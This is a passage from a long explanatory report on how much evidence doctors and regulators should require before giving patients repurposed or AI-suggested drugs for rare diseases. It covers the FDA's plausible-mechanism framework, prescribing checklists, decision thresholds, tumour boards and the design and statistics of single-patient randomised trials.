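- confirmation that the treatment reaches and changes its target
- clinical improvement beyond what the natural history would predict

The framework is still a draft, and according to McDermott's *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies* (2026), it doesn't lower the legal standard for approval or create a separate pathway. On 27 October the FDA issued a second draft, *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), which would let one licence cover several versions of a gene editor. MichBio's *One BLA, Multiple Variants* explains that developers could then use existing clinical evidence to support a new version, but would still have to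 check each guide and editor for unintended changes to DNA. A broader FDA initiative on rare diseases, announced the same month, is open for comment until 11 December and has not yet changed any rules.

Patient groups called the FDA framework's requirement for a "well-characterized natural history" vague and warned that it could exclude many rare diseases, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework May Exclude Patients It Aims To Help*. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) also says that many diseases will not qualify until researchers know more about their usual course. But the requirement is hard to drop because, without a control group, doctors can judge an improvement only by comparing it with what would probably have happened anyway.

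Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe worry instead that the approach will be used too widely. In their comment to the FDA, published by Penn LDI as *Refining FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), they support it for diseases that affect one or a few people. But they note that FDA leaders have talked about extending it, including to common diseases, where researchers could run a randomised trial. They are right to want a firm limit. Degarelix had a plausible mechanism against COVID-19, and it took a randomised trial to show that it probably didn't help.

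An old drug that an AI system links to a disease fits this framework poorly. KJ's team knew which DNA change caused his illness and built a treatment to correct it. Clonazepam, by contrast, calms nerve cells by strengthening the effect of GABA, a chemical that makes them less active. Nobody designed it to raise WAC, and the evidence that it does came from a database search and tests on skin cells.

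It would be hard to show that clonazepam meets the five criteria. The cause of Jorie's condition is known, but the drug acts on only part of it. Normal gene expression in her blood is some evidence that the drug reached its target, though blood may not reliably show what is happening in the brain. Her progress would also have to be distinguishable from the syndrome's usual course, which is hard to show. Clonazepam has one clear advantage over a gene editor, which is that doctors can gradually withdraw it, whereas a mistaken edit may be permanent.

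### More protection with an unapproved drug

These rules can give a patient more protection with an investigational drug than with an approved one, even when the evidence of benefit is equally weak. Doctors relied mainly on laboratory results when they first gave an American patient nitroxoline for *Balamuthia* and a child clonazepam for Jorie's syndrome. Nitroxoline required the FDA's permission, ethics oversight and a report on the outcome, although European doctors had prescribed it for many years. Clonazepam was already an approved drug, so it legally required only a prescription.

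Doctors already know much about the risks of an approved drug. If none of *n* patients has had a particular harm, the 95% upper limit on its risk is roughly 3/*n*. That limit is 5% for a new drug tested in 60 people, but one in 100,000 for an old drug that 300,000 people have taken, provided that doctors would have noticed and reported the harm. Doctors also know an old drug's interactions and what happens in an overdose, and the FDA has checked how the company makes it.

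But the calculation works only if the earlier patients resemble the new one. If doctors had to rely only on patients with the new disease, one unharmed patient would rule out only risks above 95%. Even if all 102 people known to have Jorie's syndrome took clonazepam without a particular harm, the upper limit on the risk of that harm would still be about 3%. The drug's record in other patients is useful, but how useful depends on how they differ from the new patient.

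A familiar drug can be deadly when it is used for a new disease. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of 755 patients on flecainide or encainide died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. The FDA had approved both drugs, which suppress irregular heartbeats, and doctors expected them to prevent sudden death in patients like these, who had irregular beats after a heart attack.

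A higher dose or longer treatment can also expose new risks. Celecoxib, the painkiller that the Alabama analysts suggested for two children, was already widely used for arthritis when researchers tested whether it could prevent bowel polyps. In that trial, published in 2005, heart attack, stroke, heart failure or death from cardiovascular disease occurred in 1.0% of people on placebo, 2.3% of those taking 200 milligrams twice a day and 3.4% of those taking 400 milligrams twice a day.

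Age can matter just as much. In the 1950s doctors gave newborns the antibiotic chloramphenicol at doses that older children could tolerate. The babies' immature livers couldn't clear the drug fast enough, and many died.

Clonazepam's record is more reassuring than these examples because doctors have long given it to young children with seizures. That experience covers children Jorie's age and also her dose, if that was in the usual range. It provides much less information about how the drug affects a child with her syndrome over several years.

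## How much evidence should there be before the first dose?

US law lets a doctor prescribe clonazepam to a child like Jorie Kraus without any evidence that it will help her, so the treating physician has to decide how much evidence is enough. Checks can rule out drugs that have no realistic chance of working or that are too dangerous. If a drug passes them all, the physician still has to judge whether it is likely enough to work, and how likely it needs to be depends on how ill the patient is.

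### Eight checks before prescribing

Epilepsy specialists have written some of the most detailed criteria. *Blueprint for clinical N-of-1 strategies* (Defelippe, Brilstra and colleagues, 2025) describes when a doctor may reasonably try an off-label drug on a patient whose epilepsy comes from a fault in a single gene. The table adapts these criteria to other diseases and adds some checks from cancer medicine.

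| Check | What the physician needs | What rules the drug out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Diagnosis | A test result that specialists accept as explaining the illness | The result is of uncertain meaning, or another disease fits better |
| 2. Cause | Evidence of what the fault does, such as leaving too little of a protein | Nobody knows what the fault does, so nobody can say what a drug should correct |
| 3. Direction | Evidence that the drug pushes the faulty process back towards normal | The drug would push it further from normal |
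| 4. Cells or animals | The expected effect in the patient's own cells, or in animals with the same fault | A reliable test shows no effect, or the opposite effect |
| 5. Drug level | The effect at a concentration that a safe dose can produce where the drug has to act | The drug works only at concentrations that no patient could safely reach |
| 6. Safety | Experience with patients of similar age and health, at a similar dose | A contraindication, or a serious harm that monitoring would catch too late |
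| 7. Interactions | A full list of the patient's other medicines | A dangerous interaction that doctors can't avoid or monitor |
| 8. Alternatives | A search for standard treatments and open trials | A better-supported option that the patient could have instead |

The table follows the reasoning from the disease to the patient, but a physician doesn't have to work in that order. Looking up contraindications and interactions takes minutes, so it makes sense to do this before paying for laboratory work.

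Geneticists sort variants into five classes, from benign to pathogenic, and Defelippe and colleagues accept only patients whose variant is in the top two. A variant of "uncertain significance", the middle class, may be harmless, in which case the patient's illness has some other cause and a drug that corrects the variant's effect would not help.

Even with a definite diagnosis, a physician may not know which way the drug should act. Samanta (2026), in *Precision Therapeutics for Monogenic Epilepsies*, explains that most children with Dravet syndrome, a severe epilepsy, have too little of a sodium channel because of a variant in the gene SCN1A. Common seizure medicines that block sodium channels can make their seizures worse. Babies with overactive variants in a related gene, SCN2A, often do well on the same medicines, but people with underactive SCN2A variants may get worse. A physician who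 knows only that a patient has a harmful SCN2A variant therefore can't tell whether carbamazepine, one of these medicines, is sensible or dangerous.

Quinidine, an old malaria and heart drug, passed the early checks for another epilepsy but did less well on the later ones. Some children have severe seizures because a variant in the gene KCNT1 makes a potassium channel overactive, and quinidine blocks that channel. *Precision medicine and therapies of the future* describes a 2014 experiment in which quinidine reduced the current through the channel for all seven variants tested. But the researchers used 300 micromolar, which is 20 to 50 times the blood concentration of about 6 to 15 micromolar that doctors usually aim for when they prescribe quinidine for heart rhythm. This is a good reason to doubt that quinidine would work in patients, but it doesn't rule the drug out, because a lower concentration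 may still partly block the channel.

Concentration can also count in a drug's favour. Premaratne and Ameratunga (2026), in *Off-target drug repurposing for rare and ultra-rare cancers*, give the example of rucaparib, a cancer drug that also acts on CDK16, an enzyme that is not its intended target. It needs a concentration of about 0.22 micromolar to do this in cells, and the approved dose produces peak blood levels of 2 to 9 micromolar. Even if blood proteins bound 70% of the drug, at least 0.6 micromolar would be free to act. Rucaparib passes this check, although that doesn't show that blocking CDK16 would help a patient.

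Laboratories can sometimes test drugs on a cancer patient's own cells within four or five days. Premaratne and Ameratunga cite a study in which doctors used such a test to choose treatments for 56 patients. In 30 patients, the new treatment controlled the disease at least 1.3 times as long as the previous one had. This is encouraging, but the study had no control group.

Quinidine's safety is a more serious problem than its concentration. It can cause dangerous heart rhythms and sudden death, and it interacts with many other drugs, according to *Therapeutic Drug Monitoring of Quinidine in Pediatric Patients with KCNT1 Genetic Variants*. Interactions are especially likely in these children because they often take several seizure medicines. Phenytoin, for example, makes the body break down quinidine faster. If a doctor sets the quinidine dose while a child is taking phenytoin and later stops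 the phenytoin, the quinidine level could rise dangerously.

Children also need a separate check on dose. *Off-Label Prescribing in Pediatric Population* says that GRADE, a widely used method for assessing medical evidence, doesn't adequately cover safety, how to choose a dose, or whether a suitable form of the drug exists. A toddler, for example, may need a fraction of a tablet that parents can't measure accurately. *Guideline for the management of pediatric off-label use of drugs in China* recommends BRAvO, a framework introduced in 2021 to help doctors weigh the benefits and risks of off-label drugs for children.

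A doctor considering quinidine today should also look for open trials before giving the first dose, because a trial might turn away a child who has recently changed medicines. Samanta lists an open trial, for children with KCNT1 epilepsy, of a drug that makes the body produce less of the KCNT1 channel. A trial may not be the better choice, though. Two girls who received a similar treatment had far fewer seizures, but both developed enlarged fluid spaces in the brain.

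Clonazepam did fairly well on these checks for Jorie. Her diagnosis and its cause were clear, the drug raised WAC in her own cells, and her syndrome had no established drug that clonazepam would replace. It was still uncertain whether clonazepam would work in her brain, how much WAC alone could help, and how her muscles would respond. None of these doubts ruled the drug out, though even a drug that passes every check may be unlikely to work.

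### How the standard slides

Doctors already require different amounts of certainty in different situations. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which doctors may treat even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly. But they want to be almost certain that a patient has lung cancer before they start chemotherapy, because it is so toxic. A sliding standard for untested drugs would likewise require less evidence when the patient is dying and the drug is safe and easy to stop, and more when the patient is stable.

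Evidence comes in degrees, but a physician must either prescribe the drug or not. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes the threshold model as the link between the strength of evidence and this yes-or-no decision. The model originally dealt with the chance that a patient has a disease, but it works equally well for the chance that a drug will help.

Suppose that a drug gives a dying patient 20 units of benefit if it works, and that its expected harm is 2 units whether or not it works. The units can be anything that measures both, such as months of good health. Treatment is worthwhile on average if the chance of success is above

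2 / 20 = 10%.

A stable patient might gain only 5 units from a drug with the same expected harm. The threshold is then

2 / 5 = 40%.

A drug with a 31% chance of working, such as the laboratory-tested candidate in the earlier calculation, therefore meets the threshold for the dying patient but not for the stable one.

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where H is the harm and B is the net benefit, meaning the benefit minus the harm. For the stable patient, B is 3, which again gives 40%. Anyone who mistakenly used the full 5 units of benefit would get 29% and wrongly approve the drug.

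The thresholds also depend on what the patient cares about. If a family minds the side effects twice as much as the physician assumed, the harm counts as 4 units, and the thresholds rise to 20% and 80%.

The same numbers can help a physician decide whether to wait for more evidence. Suppose a second, independent laboratory test has a sensitivity and specificity of 80%. If the drug passes, its chance of working rises from 31% to 64%, and if it fails, the chance falls to 10%. For the stable patient, these two probabilities are on opposite sides of the 40% threshold, so the test is worth waiting for. For the dying patient, the drug would still be right at the 10% threshold even if it failed, so the test is very unlikely to change the decision, and the patient may die while waiting for it.

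Being able to stop the drug also lowers the threshold. Suppose that the stable patient's physician will stop the drug after two months if it hasn't worked, and that a failed attempt then costs only 0.5 units of harm. Success still brings a net benefit of 3 units, so the threshold falls to

1 / (1 + 3/0.5) ≈ 14%,

and the drug with a 31% chance now passes. But this works only if the physician can tell after two months whether the drug is helping, which is difficult in a child who is developing anyway. It also requires a drug that patients can stop safely. Clonazepam only partly qualifies, because patients who have taken it regularly need to reduce the dose gradually.

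### Objections to a sliding standard

One objection is that desperation can lower the standard too far. If a cure is worth 200 units and the expected harm is still 2, any chance of a cure above 1% justifies treatment, and a desperate family can easily persuade itself that a drug's chance is that high. But a dying patient can still lose time or comfort, or miss a better treatment.

A large Australian study suggests this is a real danger. Lin, Thavaneswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Genomic Therapy Matching in Rare and Refractory Cancers*, followed 3,383 adults with advanced cancer whose doctors had tested their tumours for mutations. When trial evidence supported matching a drug to the mutation, patients who received the matched drug lived for a median of 21.2 months, compared with 12.8 months with unmatched treatment. Other patients received a drug used for a different type of cancer only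 because the tumours shared a mutation. After adjustment for differences between patients, their death rate was 40% higher than with unmatched treatment (95% confidence interval 0% to 96% higher). The patients weren't randomised, so these drugs may not have caused the extra deaths, but there was no sign that they helped.

Managed Healthcare Executive's *Australian study finds genomic therapy matching improves survival* (2026) quotes the researchers' advice to discourage such repurposing outside trials, or at least to discuss other options with the patient. Premaratne and Ameratunga reply that the study compared these patients with others who received different treatments, whereas many people with rare cancers have no other treatments left. They are right that the study can't show what those patients should do. But a lack of alternatives doesn't make a drug more likely to work. Premaratne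 and Ameratunga also want doctors to use such drugs within trials, starting with low doses when the evidence is weak.

A related objection is that hope has downsides. In the Drug Rediscovery Protocol, a Dutch trial that gives people with advanced cancer existing drugs off-label, 28.4% of patients had severe side effects. Emile Voest, who leads the trial, also warns of cost and unequal access when doctors prescribe such drugs outside trials, according to The ASCO Post's *DRUP Trial Investigates Use of Off-Label Drugs*. The calculation should include these downsides, along with the days a patient spends travelling to hospital. If they double the dying patient's expected harm to 4 units, the threshold rises to 20%, and the drug with a 31% chance still passes.

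The numbers are also guesses, since nobody can say that a child's first steps are worth exactly 5 units. But a physician can check how wrong the guesses would have to be to change the decision. For the dying patient, the 31% chance is enough unless the harm is more than three times the estimate. For the stable patient, the decision changes if the benefit is about 6.5 units instead of 5. The physician can therefore be fairly confident about treating the dying patient, but needs better evidence to decide about the stable one.

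The most worrying objection is that reasoning from mechanisms has often misled doctors. The first reported child who took quinidine for KCNT1 epilepsy went four months without seizures. Of the next two patients, one improved greatly and the other not at all. Researchers then ran a blinded, placebo-controlled trial in six patients with KCNT1 variants and epilepsy that causes seizures during sleep. *Treating Epilepsy with Natural Products* reports that quinidine didn't help them, and Samanta adds that it harmed the heart at fairly low levels in the blood. In a review of 80 patients, seizures fell by at least half in only 20, some of whom might have improved without the drug. Patients with the same variant often responded differently.

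A similar argument worked much better for 4-aminopyridine, which blocks a different potassium channel that is overactive in some people with variants in the gene KCNA2. Nine of 11 patients with overactive variants benefited, according to Samanta. Before anyone was treated, the arguments for the two drugs would have looked about equally good, so a doctor couldn't have known which drug would do better. Physicians should therefore assume that a drug supported by even a good mechanistic argument has a modest chance of working (one in four would have been about right for quinidine), and should check carefully whether it works once the patient is taking it.

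### Who should judge?

A physician who has spent months looking for a drug for a patient is badly placed to estimate whether it will work. Independent experts can help. EpiCARE, a European network for rare and complex epilepsies, has a panel that does this for genetic epilepsy. Its paper *Clinical N-of-1 strategies with off-label precision treatments for monogenic epilepsies* describes the panel, which includes neurologists, clinical pharmacologists, geneticists and experts in trial methods.

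The physician first gets the patient's consent to discuss the case with experts in the network, then sends the panel a form describing the treatment plan. A local pharmacist or the panel's pharmacologist can help with the section on the drug. The panel aims to answer urgent requests within two weeks and others within a month. It may support the plan, suggest changes, such as a different dose, or advise against it. It can also put the physician in touch with others who are planning the same treatment, which is useful when each hospital has only one such patient.

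The panel only advises, and it doesn't replace the hospital's own review or an ethics committee. It also considers how the physician will find out whether the drug works, so the physician can't easily put that question off. Jorie's case would have been outside its scope because her doctors weren't treating epilepsy. Two weeks could also be too long for a patient as ill as Joseph Coates.

Cancer hospitals have more experience with such panels, called molecular tumour boards, in which specialists try to match drugs to the mutations in a patient's tumour. *Genomically matched therapy in advanced solid tumors* (2025) reports the best test of whether this helps. A board reviewed 897 patients, and the researchers randomly assigned 400 of them to matched treatment or standard care. Tumours shrank substantially in 17.5% of patients on matched treatment and 10% of those on standard care. The median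 time before the cancer grew or the patient died was 3.5 months with matched treatment and 2.8 months with standard care. After a year, 22.0% of patients on matched treatment were alive and their cancer had not grown, compared with 8.3% on standard care, so a minority seem to have gained much more than the medians suggest. Overall survival was similar in the two groups, but 52% of patients crossed over to the other treatment, which could have hidden a difference.

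Boards can learn from their suggestions only if they find out what happened to the patients. *Time dependent outcomes modeling in a real-world analysis*, a study of a tumour board in Hamburg, had structured follow-up for only 326 of 854 patients (38%). At least 264 patients received a targeted drug, about half of them off-label.

The Drug Rediscovery Protocol is much better designed for learning. Haj Mohammad, Timmer and colleagues (2024) describe the trial in *The evolution of precision oncology*. It enrolls adults with advanced cancer who have no standard treatment left. The trial team matches each patient's mutation to an available drug using rules written in advance, and groups patients by cancer type, mutation and drug. The team closes a group if none of its first eight patients benefits. Otherwise, it enrolls another 16 and counts the treatment as promising if at least five of the 24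 benefit.

Closing a group early if none of its first eight patients benefit limits how many patients receive a drug that doesn't work. If a drug helps only 10% of patients, there is a 43% chance (0.9⁸) that the group will close early. If it helps 30%, the chance of closing the group by mistake is only about 6% (0.7⁸).

By November 2023 more than 1,500 patients had started treatment. The team found that 33% of patients benefited, meaning that the tumour shrank substantially or the disease stayed stable for at least 16 weeks. Results varied widely between drugs. Nivolumab, an immunotherapy, helped 63% of patients whose tumours had a particular defect in DNA repair, and Dutch insurers now pay for that use. Palbociclib and ribociclib, two drugs that block cell division, also plausibly matched their patients' mutations. But among 139 people who took one of them in the Dutch trial or a similar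 Australian programme, only 15% benefited and nobody's tumour shrank enough to count as a response. The researchers stopped enrolling patients for these drugs and published the result, so other doctors can avoid repeating the failure.

The team has since reported on over 1,600 patients, including 67 (about 4%) "exceptional responders", whose cancer disappeared or didn't grow for at least two years. The Dutch trial has no control group, so some patients who seemed to benefit may simply have had slow-growing tumours. Its groups are often tiny, with a median of two patients, so even a national programme provides little evidence about the rarest combinations of cancer and mutation. But it does record failures, which would be the most useful feature to copy for AI suggestions.

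### Should AI suggestions face a higher bar?

There is a case for asking for more evidence when an AI system suggests a drug than when an experienced colleague suggests the same drug for the same patient. A language model can give a convincing explanation for a drug that doesn't work, and may give the same wrong answer each time, so asking it again is a poor check. Hazra and Anandaram cite evidence that models do worse on medical tests when researchers swap the generic and brand names of drugs, which should make no difference. A system that compares thousands of drugs will also find some that look promising by chance, while a colleague's suggestion is more likely to come from having seen the drug help a similar patient.

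The arguments for requiring less evidence are reasons to consider AI suggestions, but they don't justify giving a patient a drug on weaker evidence. AI can find drugs that specialists overlook. For example, the doctor who treated the surgeon with Castleman disease had never thought of using adalimumab. Colleagues also have biases, such as remembering a striking recovery and forgetting the patients who didn't improve. And many patients have no specialist to consult, so demanding extra evidence could leave them with no suggestion at all.

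In *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2025) give an argument for holding AI and clinicians to the same standard. They discuss AI tools in general, and their main example is a chatbot that seeks patients' consent to surgery. They argue that hospitals should judge a tool by its risks and benefits, even if nobody can explain how it reaches its answers, and should add safeguards in proportion to the risk. They add that clinicians also give inaccurate and biased information, so it would be unreasonable to demand perfection only from AI.

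Using the same bar for AI and human drug suggestions makes the most sense, because a drug's benefits and harms are the same whoever suggests it. The source should affect the physician's estimate of how likely the drug is to work. If a colleague has seen a drug help three of ten similar patients, 30% is a reasonable starting guess. A drug from near the top of an AI's list might start at 10%, or lower if nobody knows how the system's earlier suggestions turned out. For the dying patient with a 10% threshold, the colleague's drug passes easily and the AI's is borderline. If a good laboratory test then raised the estimate for the AI's drug to 31%, the physician would have as much reason to prescribe it as the colleague's.

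## How is a randomised trial in one patient run?

An N-of-1 trial switches a patient repeatedly between a drug and a comparator, because patients get better or worse for many reasons besides the drug. Those other reasons make the simplest method, comparing her condition before and after the first dose, unreliable for most drugs. Doctors use that method every day, and it can be enough when a drug has a dramatic effect.

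### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

One problem is the disease's natural history, the course it would take without treatment. Jorie Kraus, for example, might have begun toddling that spring even without clonazepam. Conversely, in a disease that gets steadily worse, a drug that halves the rate of decline can look useless because the patient still declines.

Regression to the mean is harder to notice. People tend to see a doctor, and to start new drugs, when their symptoms are unusually bad. Suppose that a patient's weekly symptom score averages 5 out of 10, and that each week's score has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous week's. If she starts a drug in a week when her score is 8, her expected score a week later is

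5 + 0.5 × (8 − 5) = 6.5,

even if the drug does nothing. After four weeks it is about 5.2. She has improved by nearly 3 points, and both she and her doctor are likely to credit the drug.

Other parts of a patient's care also tend to change at the same time. A family that has just found a possible treatment may add physiotherapy sessions or see the doctor more often.

Expectation can make a drug look worse as well as better. Proto (2021), a medical magazine, describes a man it calls Noah, who had stopped taking three cholesterol-lowering statins because of muscle pain. In a year-long study, he took a statin for four months, a placebo for four and nothing for four, in mixed order. He felt so bad in the early months that he nearly left, but he was taking the placebo at the time. When he later took the statin, he felt fine. After seeing his results he went back on a statin, and four years later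 the pain had not returned.

When a family has high hopes for a drug and starts it when the patient's symptoms are worse than usual, expectation and regression to the mean both make the drug look better than it is. A longer open-label trial doesn't solve this, since the patient still switches only once. If she switches several times in an unpredictable order, and improves each time she takes the drug and worsens each time she stops, coincidence is a much less plausible explanation.

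### The 1986 asthma trial

In 1953, researchers proposed single-patient trials for mild illnesses, but few doctors took notice until 1986. That year, Gordon Guyatt and colleagues at McMaster University in Canada described a trial in a 65-year-old man with uncontrolled asthma. He was taking four drugs, and his doctors doubted that two of them, theophylline and ipratropium, were helping.

They tested theophylline against an identical-looking placebo while he kept taking his other three drugs. According to Patient Worthy's *N-of-1* (2019), he took each for ten days at a time and rated his own symptoms. After four rounds, the doctors found that he was much worse on theophylline. They stopped it, and he stayed better. A James Lind Library history that Guyatt co-wrote adds that his asthma was much better controlled even on a lower dose of steroids. A second trial showed that ipratropium was helping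 him.

Guyatt told Proto that both he and the patient had suspected the wrong drug. Without the trial, they might well have stopped ipratropium, which was helping, and kept theophylline, which was making him ill. Theophylline was a standard asthma treatment at the time, but a drug that helps most patients can still harm one of them, and the doctor may not be able to tell by watching the patient.

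### Which diseases and drugs are suitable?

The disease has to be chronic and fairly stable, so that the patient is in a similar state at the start of each period. It must also cause symptoms that the patient can rate, or have a reliable laboratory measure. Kravitz and Duan (2022), in *Conduct and Implementation of Personalized Trials in Research and Practice*, contrast severe COVID-19, which may kill the patient before she can switch treatments, with long COVID, whose symptoms last long enough for many switches. A disease whose main danger is a sudden stroke is also unsuitable, because the patient may have no symptoms to compare before the stroke.

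The drug should take effect and wear off quickly. Kravitz and Duan's example of a good candidate is inhaled levodopa for Parkinson's disease, which works within minutes and wears off after a few hours. Bisphosphonates, which strengthen bone, would be very poor candidates because they remain in the body for a very long time. A drug whose dose needs frequent adjustment is also a poor choice, since the doctor would have to adjust it without knowing whether the patient was taking it.

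There also has to be real doubt about whether the drug works for this patient, which is nearly always the case for an AI suggestion. The other conditions rule out more patients. Joseph Coates was far too ill for such a trial, but the young woman with cyclic vomiting could have compared isopropyl alcohol with another strong-smelling liquid over a series of attacks.

Some doctors start with an open-label run-in before the first randomised period, so they can find a tolerable dose and drop the drug early if it clearly does nothing. This is sensible because it avoids months of wasted effort, as long as nobody counts the run-in as evidence that the drug works.

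### Choosing what to measure

The measure should be something the patient or family cares about and can record often. AHRQ's *Design and Implementation of N-of-1 Trials* (2014), a guide from a US health research agency, suggests choosing one or two main outcomes. It describes the choice between an established questionnaire, which may miss what matters to this patient, and a new measure that fits her well but is untested. A compromise is a questionnaire with standard wording that lets the patient fill in her most important symptoms.

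Measures can be specific to one patient. Proto gives the example of a person with dementia who pulls a suitcase out of the closet when she feels stressed. A sensor on the suitcase could count how often this happens. The count could work well for comparing her with herself at different times, though it would be no use for comparing her with other patients.

The doctor also needs to measure side effects. If a drug reduces pain but makes the patient sleepy during the day, the doctor can report the two results separately or combine them into one score, weighted by how much the patient minds pain and sleepiness. A single score makes the decision easier, but only if the doctor chooses the weights before seeing the results. Otherwise, she may be tempted to pick weights that favour the drug everyone hoped would work.

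### Putting the periods in order

The usual design divides the trial into pairs of periods. In each pair, the patient takes the drug in one period and the placebo in the other, and a coin toss or a computer decides which comes first. Pairing gives her equal time on each treatment and ensures that a trial that ends early still has some complete comparisons.

The order of treatments matters because the patient's condition may be changing anyway. Suppose a child improves by 1 point each period without treatment. If the order is placebo, drug, placebo, drug, then the drug always comes one period after the placebo and appears to add 1 point even if it does nothing. If the order is placebo, drug, drug, placebo, the drug gains a point in the first pair and loses one in the second, so the trend cancels out. If the order within each of two pairs is randomised, there is a 50% chance that the same treatment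 comes first in both pairs and the trend does not cancel out.

AHRQ therefore recommends a deliberately balanced order when there are fewer than four pairs and a steady trend is the main worry. With more pairs, randomisation is safer, because it also protects on average against influences nobody thought of. For example, a patient who always took a sedating drug at weekends might not notice that it made her sleepy, because she slept late on those days anyway.

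### Keeping the treatment secret

Someone outside the trial, usually a pharmacist, randomises the order of the treatments and prepares capsules that look the same. The doctor and patient see only the number of each treatment period. This is hard to arrange because few doctors in ordinary practice have access to a pharmacy that can make matching capsules. A trial in a toddler may need two liquids that taste the same.

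Some specialists think blinding is often unnecessary. Kravitz and Duan point out that a patient choosing between two pain treatments may care only about which one makes her feel better, not whether part of the benefit comes from expectation. This argument is reasonable when both treatments are known to work in other people. It is much weaker for an AI suggestion, because the main doubt is whether the drug does anything at all, and a placebo effect isn't worth years of side effects. It is weaker still when hopeful parents are rating a young child.

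Side effects can also reveal which treatment the patient is taking. A parent might notice the drowsiness from clonazepam within a day. The doctor can check how serious the problem is by asking the parents to guess the treatment at the end of each period, before anyone reveals the order. If they guess right nearly every time, their ratings are less trustworthy, and a video scored by a stranger who doesn't know when it was recorded would be better evidence.

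### Period length, washout and carryover

Each period has to be long enough for the drug to reach its full effect and for the effect of the previous treatment to fade. Doctors can use the previous drug's half-life, the time the body takes to remove half of it, to estimate roughly how long the fading takes. After five half-lives, about 3% of the drug remains. Clonazepam has a half-life of roughly 30 to 40 hours in adults, so reaching that level takes about a week. But the effect may last longer than the drug, and a child who learned to walk during one period would keep that ability however long the gap before the next.

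Carryover usually makes a good drug look worse than it is. If a drug lowers a symptom score by 2 points and half of this effect lasts throughout the next placebo period, the scores for the two periods will differ by only 1 point, and the doctor may conclude that the drug isn't worth taking.

One solution to carryover is a washout, a gap without treatment between periods. Another is to switch immediately but ignore the scores from the first few days of each period. AHRQ shows that the second method can be quicker when the patient switches between two active drugs. If the old drug takes three days to wear off and the new one takes two days to work fully, a washout followed by the new drug takes five days. Switching at once takes three, because the two processes overlap. It also avoids leaving the patient untreated, though it is unsafe if the two drugs interact. Statisticians can try to estimate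 carryover and subtract it, but this depends on assumptions that a few periods can't test, so it is better to design the trial to avoid the problem.

### When to stop, and what to do with the result

Some reasons for stopping are obvious, such as a serious side effect or a patient who no longer wants to continue. Stopping because the drug seems to be working is riskier. Suppose that a useless drug is equally likely to come out better or worse than placebo in each pair. Over six pairs, it has a 45% chance of being two pairs ahead at some point. A doctor who checks after every pair and stops as soon as the drug is two ahead would therefore judge many useless drugs effective.

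A trial can still stop early. The doctor can write down in advance when to check the results and how strong the evidence must be for stopping, and a statistician can check how often a useless drug would pass under this plan. Preferably, someone other than the person rating the symptoms should look at the interim results.

The doctor and family should also agree on a decision rule before the first period, because it is much harder to agree on a fair rule after the trial, when everybody knows which decision it would lead to. The rule should cover the smallest improvement that would justify continuing the drug, which side effects would outweigh that improvement, and what will happen if the result is unclear. For a drug that the child might take for decades, "stop unless it clearly helps" would usually be a better default than "continue unless it clearly doesn't".

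### A worked example

Suppose an adult patient completes four pairs of two-week periods. She rates her symptoms every evening from 0 to 10, where higher scores are worse, and the doctor averages the scores from the second week of each period. She and the doctor have agreed that an improvement of 1 point would be worthwhile.

| Pair | Order | Score on drug | Score on placebo | Difference (drug minus placebo) |
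|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drug, placebo | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| 2 | Placebo, drug | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| 3 | Placebo, drug | 4 | 7 | −3 |
| 4 | Drug, placebo | 4 | 6 | −2 |

The mean difference is −2.0. The differences have a standard deviation of 0.82, so the standard error of the mean is 0.82 / √4 ≈ 0.41. The usual test for paired data is the t-test, which divides the mean by its standard error:

t = −2.0 / 0.41 ≈ −4.9, with 3 degrees of freedom.

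This gives a p-value of about 0.016, so a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 1.6% of the time if the drug had no effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from −3.3 to −0.7. The drug seems to help, although the true benefit could be slightly less than the 1 point they agreed on.

A randomisation test is less encouraging. It starts from the fact that chance decided the order in each pair. If the drug did nothing, the patient would have had the same two scores in each pair whichever treatment came first, and the order would have affected only whether the difference was positive or negative. With four pairs there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 equally likely sets of signs. Only one gives a mean of −2.0, and only one gives +2.0. The two-sided p-value is therefore

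2 / 16 = 0.125,

well above the conventional limit of 0.05.

The two tests differ because the t-test assumes more. Under its assumptions, the similarity of the four differences suggests that the patient's scores don't vary much by chance, which makes a mean of −2.0 hard to explain by chance alone. This is valid if the differences are independent and normally distributed, but four differences are too few to check either assumption. The randomisation test relies only on the coin tosses, but four tosses can't produce a p-value below 0.125, however well the drug works. The lowest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.063, with five pairs and 2/64, or 0.031, with six. A two-sided result below 0.05 therefore requires at least six pairs, and with exactly six, the patient has to do better on the drug in every pair. With two-week periods, six pairs take 24 weeks instead of the 16 needed for four.

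(A fixed or heavily restricted order makes the randomisation test weaker still. If the doctor allows only the balanced orders for each set of two pairs, four pairs have just four possible orders, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.5.)

More frequent measurements improve precision less than one might expect, because a patient who feels bad on Monday will probably feel bad on Tuesday. Six periods of 14 days give 84 daily scores, but if each day's score has a correlation of 0.8 with the previous day's, they estimate the patient's average about as precisely as ten independent scores would.

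### Should one patient's trial have to reach p < 0.05?

The 0.05 limit helps keep researchers from announcing treatments that don't work. A doctor treating one patient instead has to decide whether the drug is likely enough to be helping the patient, which depends partly on how plausible a benefit seemed before the trial.

Take the laboratory-tested AI suggestion from the earlier calculation, which had a 31% chance of working. Suppose that the patient will continue the drug only if it wins all four pairs, and that a drug that works has an 80% chance of doing this. A useless drug has a chance of 1 in 16. Of 100 such patients, the drug helps 31, and about 25 of these see it win all four pairs. It doesn't help the other 69, but about 4 of them also see four wins. The chance that the drug works for a patient who has seen four wins is therefore

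25 / (25 + 4) ≈ 85%.

For a drug that started with a 10% probability of helping, the same result raises that probability to only 59%. Four pairs can therefore be very informative without reaching statistical significance, but a drug that seemed unlikely to help needs more pairs. The rule would also lead about 6 of the 31 patients whom the drug helps to give it up.

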